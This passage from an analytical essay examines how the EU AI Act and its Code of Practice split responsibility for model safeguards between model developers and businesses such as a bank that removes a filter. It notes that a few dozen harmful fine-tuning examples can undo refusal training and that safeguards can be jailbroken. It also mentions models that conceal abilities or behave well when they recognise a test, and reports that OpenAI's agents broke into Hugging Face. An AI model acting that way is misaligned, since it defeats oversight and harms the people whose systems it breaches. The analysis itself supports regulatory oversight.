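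The original provider is exempt from this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The new provider can therefore be left with all the duties and much less information because of one sentence in the terms of use. A separate rule covers a company that builds a high-risk system from someone else's parts. The company and its supplier must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the company needs to comply. The current text lists AI models among those parts, and the exemption for open-source suppliers doesn't cover general-purpose models. The Omnibus also made breaches of either rule punishable by fines.

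Supervision is divided in a similar way. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. It is also the only supervisor of most systems built by the model's own provider, so it can examine both the model and the filters of a service like ChatGPT. When a bank builds a lending assistant on another company's model, the AI Office supervises the model's provider, and a national authority, normally the financial supervisor, supervises the bank. In that case, neither authority is directly responsible for both q (the model's chance of acting harmfully) and b (the chance that a safeguard stops the harm).

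### Safeguards in the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice describes how model providers can meet these duties. Independent experts led the drafting, and the Commission published the final version in July 2025. The most relevant part here is the *Safety & Security Chapter*, which applies to models with systemic risk and is available from the Future of Life Institute.

Signing the Code gives a company less legal protection than some early descriptions suggested. CSET and *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025) both said signatories would benefit from a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators would assume they complied with the Act. A recital of the Omnibus now states that these codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Providers may still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, but a regulator doesn't have to assume a filter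 is good enough just because its developer followed the Code.

Recital (b) states that the chapter is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk "and not AI systems". But it adds that those providers should consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee them, the system architecture, the computing resources available when the model runs, and "other software into which the model may be integrated". The recital includes these because they affect what the model does, for example by changing how well safeguards work.

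The chapter's glossary also treats versions with different tools or safeguards as versions of one model. In it, "the model" usually means all the versions that together create the systemic risk, including the most advanced versions with few or no safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would therefore be two versions of one model, and the provider's report to the AI Office would have to explain how their safeguards and risks differ. Under this definition, a classifier that would fail the copying test can still help distinguish one "model version" from another.

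Before releasing a model, a provider that follows the Code identifies the systemic risks, which always include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. It analyses each risk by testing the model, working out how harm could happen, and estimating its probability and severity. It then compares the result with criteria it set in advance. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider adds safeguards and starts again by identifying the risks.

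Service A's model, for example, answers 200 of 10,000 risky requests harmfully, and its filter stops 90% of those answers. If the provider accepts at most 50 harmful answers, the model fails without the filter but passes with it, because only 20 answers then reach users, although the model's weights are the same. Real criteria would be more complicated, since the Code requires risk tiers defined in terms of capability for the four risks above. Providers may add the model's propensities and risk estimates to those tiers.

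The provider also has to include a safety margin, partly because users may get round a safeguard or someone may switch it off. If the filter stopped only 80% of the harmful answers, 40 would reach users and Service A would still pass, but if it stopped only 70%, 60 would reach users and the service would fail. The size of the margin depends on how far the provider thinks b could fall, which is hard to know before attackers have tried the service.

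Commitment 5 of the chapter gives eight examples of safety mitigations:

| Example in the Code | Level | Term it mainly changes |
|---|---|---|
| "filtering and cleaning training data" | Model | q |
| "monitoring and filtering the model's inputs and/or outputs" | Deployment | b, or n if bans follow |
| "changing the model behaviour in the interests of safety", such as refusal training | Model | q |
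| "staging the access to the model", such as admitting vetted users first | Deployment | n |
| "offering tools for other actors to use" | Deployment, if others use them | Usually b |
| Techniques that give "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" | Depends on the technique | Usually q |
| "techniques to enable safe ecosystems of AI agents", such as identifying models | Mostly deployment | b or n |
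| "other emerging safety mitigations", such as making a model's reasoning transparent | Either | Varies |

Under the commitment, all these measures are meant to ensure that the systemic risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable. At least three of the examples leave the weights unchanged, so a provider can use a filter or a list of approved customers to make its model's risk acceptable under the Code. Under OpenAI's framework, both kinds of safeguard also count toward release.

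Safeguards count only if they are robust enough against attacks such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning, given how the provider plans to release the model. If Service A's developer published the weights, it couldn't rely on the filter, and the model would again be over the limit.

The Code also exempts a model from all of the chapter's security measures against theft if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This is presumably because a thief gains little from a weaker model. But the condition compares only capabilities, while a provider estimating harm would also want to know whether the stolen model is more likely to comply with harmful requests.

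### Testing and monitoring under the Code

The evaluation appendix requires tests of both capability and safeguards. Testers have to draw out as much of the model's capability as a relevant attacker could, and match the tools and software that customers are likely to use. They should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards and enough engineering support to find refusals that would make the model seem less capable than it is. This addresses the problem Bowen and colleagues found in older reports, where refusals could be mistaken for inability.

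The provider must also test how well its safeguards work, and the testing must be more thorough the more its decision depends on them. If a company's case rests almost entirely on one classifier, it has to test that classifier more thoroughly than it would if its model couldn't do the dangerous task at all. The provider should examine whether anyone has already bypassed a safeguard and how likely the safeguard is to become less effective. The glossary mentions varying the strength of safeguards as one way to show that a test is sound, which is close to the removal test.

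In its report to the AI Office, the provider compares the risk with its safeguards in place to the risk when testers have fully elicited the model's abilities. This comparison shows what the safeguards prevent together but not what each prevents, as do the results before and after mitigation that Bowen and colleagues called for. Results with only the filter or only the refusal training would have to come from the more detailed safeguard tests. The chapter doesn't explicitly require those results, though the AI Office could ask for more information.

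Signatories publish only summaries of these reports, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET criticises this as a serious limit on public scrutiny. Emmerson and colleagues note that the law doesn't specify which technical tests give meaningful evidence about these risks. They organised their public benchmarks around the Code's four categories to help fill this gap, but warn that the scores don't measure legal compliance.

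After release, providers continue to monitor the model. A company that offers its own chatbot must monitor the model as part of that chatbot. It can learn from user feedback, bug bounties, breaches of its usage rules and privacy-preserving logs. It must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. These evaluators could run the same prompts on both versions and measure the difference directly.

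The Code makes an exception for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one the provider has already assessed. Equal capability scores aren't enough, because the provider must also know of no difference in safeguards that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially. A copy of Service A's model without the filter would have the same capabilities but would probably fail this condition, because it produces ten times as many harmful answers.

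Providers have to update their reports when a change undermines the case for accepting the risk. The Code's examples include new training, new tools and material changes in how other systems use the model. If the provider makes such a change deliberately, it has to finish the new assessment before putting the changed version on the market. Narrowing a filter could trigger this requirement, as new weights could, since weakening a safeguard can also undermine the case.

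### A ban that depends on safeguards

The Omnibus also introduced a ban under which an AI system's legality can depend on its safeguards. Since 2 December 2026, nobody in the EU may market a system intended to create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers other systems if they can foreseeably and reproducibly create such material and lack reasonable and adequate safeguards against it.

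Recital 12 of the Omnibus lists data cleaning, refusal training, prompt guardrails, content filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection among the possible safeguards. Some belong to the model and others to the deployment, but the provider can use either kind if the result is good enough. If two companies built services on the same image model and only one had a working filter, only that company would be acting legally. The EU rule therefore doesn't require the model itself to refuse, the approach Narayanan and Kapoor thought reasonable for such images.

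A deployer breaks the rule only by using the system for the purpose of creating the banned material. A design studio that uses an inadequately filtered system for ordinary pictures does not break it, even if the system should never have been on the market. The system's provider must add the missing safeguards, and is usually better placed to do so than each of its customers.

### A bank that changes the filter

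Suppose a bank buys access to a model with systemic risk and builds an assistant on it under its own name. The model's developer offers an optional filter against requests for help with cyberattacks. The developer must assess the model under Article 55 and give the bank the documentation required by Article 53. The bank's duties depend on what it uses the assistant for.

An assistant that only answers questions about accounts isn't high-risk. Since August 2026, the bank has had to make sure that customers know they are dealing with AI (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The Act doesn't require the bank to assess the filter, but banking and data protection law may impose other checks. If the assistant also assesses whether people can repay loans, it is high-risk, and from December 2027 the bank will have the duties of a provider and, because it uses the assistant itself, those of a deployer.

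The bank has to find out, for example, whether the lending assistant treats some applicants unfairly, while the developer has to assess whether the model could help with large-scale cyberattacks. If the bank removes the cyber filter, its tests of lending decisions may not change, but the developer's estimate of cyber risk may become too low. A company can therefore remove a safeguard that another company's legal assessment relied on.

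Suppose 100 businesses each send the model 10,000 risky requests, with the same rates as Service A. If they all use the optional filter, 2,000 harmful answers reach users. If 20 businesses turn it off, those 20 produce 4,000 harmful answers and the other 80 produce 1,600, for a total of 5,600. A developer that assumed every business used the filter would underestimate the harm by almost two thirds.

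The chapter requires the developer to explain its assumptions about how other systems will use the model, so the developer should report how many customers it expects to use the filter. If the filter is optional, the developer may not know that the bank has turned it off. The developer can make the filter compulsory for everyone who reaches the model through its interface. The bank then can't remove it, and the developer has a much better reason to count it in the harm estimate.

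The Act has no general rule that the bank must tell the developer about such a change, but their contract can require it. For a high-risk system, the Act requires them to have a written agreement. That agreement is meant to help the bank comply, so it mainly serves to get information from the developer to the bank. The developer would be wise to ask for information from the bank as well.

| What the bank does | What the bank must reassess | What the developer may have to reassess |
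|---|---|---|
| Adds its own filter | The lending assistant, with the filter on | Usually nothing |
| Removes the optional filter | The lending assistant, without the filter | Systemic risk, if its case relied on the filter |
| Fine-tunes the model lightly | The lending assistant, with the new weights | Systemic risk, if such changes weaken refusals |
| Retrains the model on a very large scale | The assistant and its changes to the model | Usually nothing about the bank's version |

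Adding a filter can also require a new conformity assessment for the lending assistant. If the bank didn't plan for a change in its original assessment, and the change affects whether the system complies, the Act treats it as a substantial modification, which requires a new assessment. A filter could affect compliance, for example, by wrongly blocking applicants who write in a certain dialect.

The bank becomes a model provider only if its change to the weights is large enough. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines give an indicative threshold of one third of the computation used to train the original model. If the original training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the bank would have to use more than 10²⁵. Fine-tuning with 10²¹ operations would use one ten-thousandth of that. Above the threshold, the bank takes on a model provider's duties for its modification, including those in Article 55 if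 the modified model has systemic risk.

The amount of computation is easy to measure but is a poor guide to how much fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour. As the Frontier Model Forum noted, a few dozen harmful examples can be enough to undo refusal training. The bank could therefore make the model far more willing to help attackers while staying well below the threshold. The original developer would still be the model's provider, even though it might not know about the new behaviour. The developer can test the new version and keep its filters around it if the bank fine-tunes through the developer's own service, but not if the bank fine-tunes downloaded weights.

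If someone then uses the assistant for a serious cyberattack, a developer that follows the Code must send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved. Its later analysis of the causes must cover the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. These reports could eventually be good evidence for dividing responsibility, because they describe what the model did and why nothing stopped it. But the developer can only include what it knows about the bank's system.

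### Harms that model rules can miss

Terren argued in May 2025, before the Code was final, that the Act focuses too much on the properties of models and too little on the institutions that use them. The Act doesn't systematically assess whether an institution has the staff, incentives and legal safeguards to use AI responsibly. A multinational with its own lawyers and auditors gets the same risk classification as a small recruitment platform that buys a finished tool. Terren also considers the monitoring of high-risk systems too narrow, because providers do most of it and focus on technical compliance and serious incidents.

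This criticism is too strong as a description of the whole Act, because the high-risk rules apply to systems with particular uses, and deployers have duties of their own. But it is more accurate for now, because the Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules. Until December 2027, a bank's lending assistant can go into use without meeting the Act's risk management or human oversight requirements, while the provider of its underlying model already has to comply with Articles 53 and 55.

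The definition of systemic risk leaves another gap. It covers only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, so it would normally exclude unfair lending decisions that a much older model could also make. The model's provider would then not have to assess those decisions under Article 55, however many banks used the model. Each bank would assess its own system, and possibly none would notice that they were all rejecting the same people.

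There are still good reasons to keep duties on model providers. The chapter lists hidden reasoning among the things providers should monitor, because third parties can't see it. The bank also has no access to the model's training data, its internal activations or a version without refusals. It can test how often the assistant gives a harmful answer, but it can't easily find out whether the model is concealing an ability or behaving well because it recognises the test. Making each customer responsible for loss of control or weapons risks would put the duty on companies that lack the means to fulfil it.

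In AI Frontiers, Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on drafts of the Code, defends it as an improvement on company frameworks. He points out that companies mostly compared capability test results with thresholds, while the Code also requires them to work out how harm could happen and estimate its probability and severity. Such estimates must account for users and safeguards, so the Code's assessments focus less narrowly on models than Terren's criticism of the Act would suggest.

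Papadatos also sees it as a weakness that companies still choose how much risk is acceptable, whereas US aviation rules set a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Two providers with identical models and filters could therefore reach opposite conclusions about release. A second weakness he identifies is that the Code does not cover models used only inside a company, although they are an important source of loss-of-control risk. This gap is smaller for models that a company later sells, because signatories agree to assess those during development too.

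According to CSET, the Code's influence outside Europe depends on how companies receive it and could be limited because signing is voluntary. But CSET thinks the Code has a better chance because it applies to models, which are so expensive to train that companies are unlikely to make a separate one for each jurisdiction. This argument is good for refusal training and data filtering but weaker for deployment safeguards, because a company could run the same weights everywhere and turn on a stricter filter only for European users. Since the Code lets companies count the filter in their harm estimates, the service in Europe could be acceptable while users elsewhere got the same model with less protection.

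### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models and order corrective measures. In *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, Stan (2026) reports that fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. AI Frontiers doubts that such fines will deter every developer, since many already spend far more than they earn.

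The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 providers and covered copyright and the safety of the most advanced models. It also warns businesses that build on these models not to dismiss the requests as a matter for OpenAI alone. A bank could benefit if the answers lead to better documentation from its supplier.

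The incidents of summer 2026 increased the pressure on the AI Office. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, who had led work on the Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. 高 describes new channels through which whistleblowers can report violations and companies building on a model can complain about its provider, as a bank might if it doesn't receive the documentation it needs.

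On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that providers should get their advanced models under control and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers the Commission's public mention of recalls in connection with specific incidents to be new. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

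National enforcement has been slower. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact, though the deadline was August 2025. National authorities will supervise most companies that build high-risk systems on someone else's model, including the bank. Delays would leave the AI Office with good information about models but much less about the filters that businesses add or remove.

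When an evaluation raises serious concerns about systemic risk, the Commission can order the provider to add safeguards, and a better filter might be enough. A recall would instead remove the model regardless of its safeguards, much as the US export-control order did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To choose between these remedies, the AI Office would need to know whether the harm came from a filter the provider can repair or from a disposition that would remain dangerous behind any available filter.
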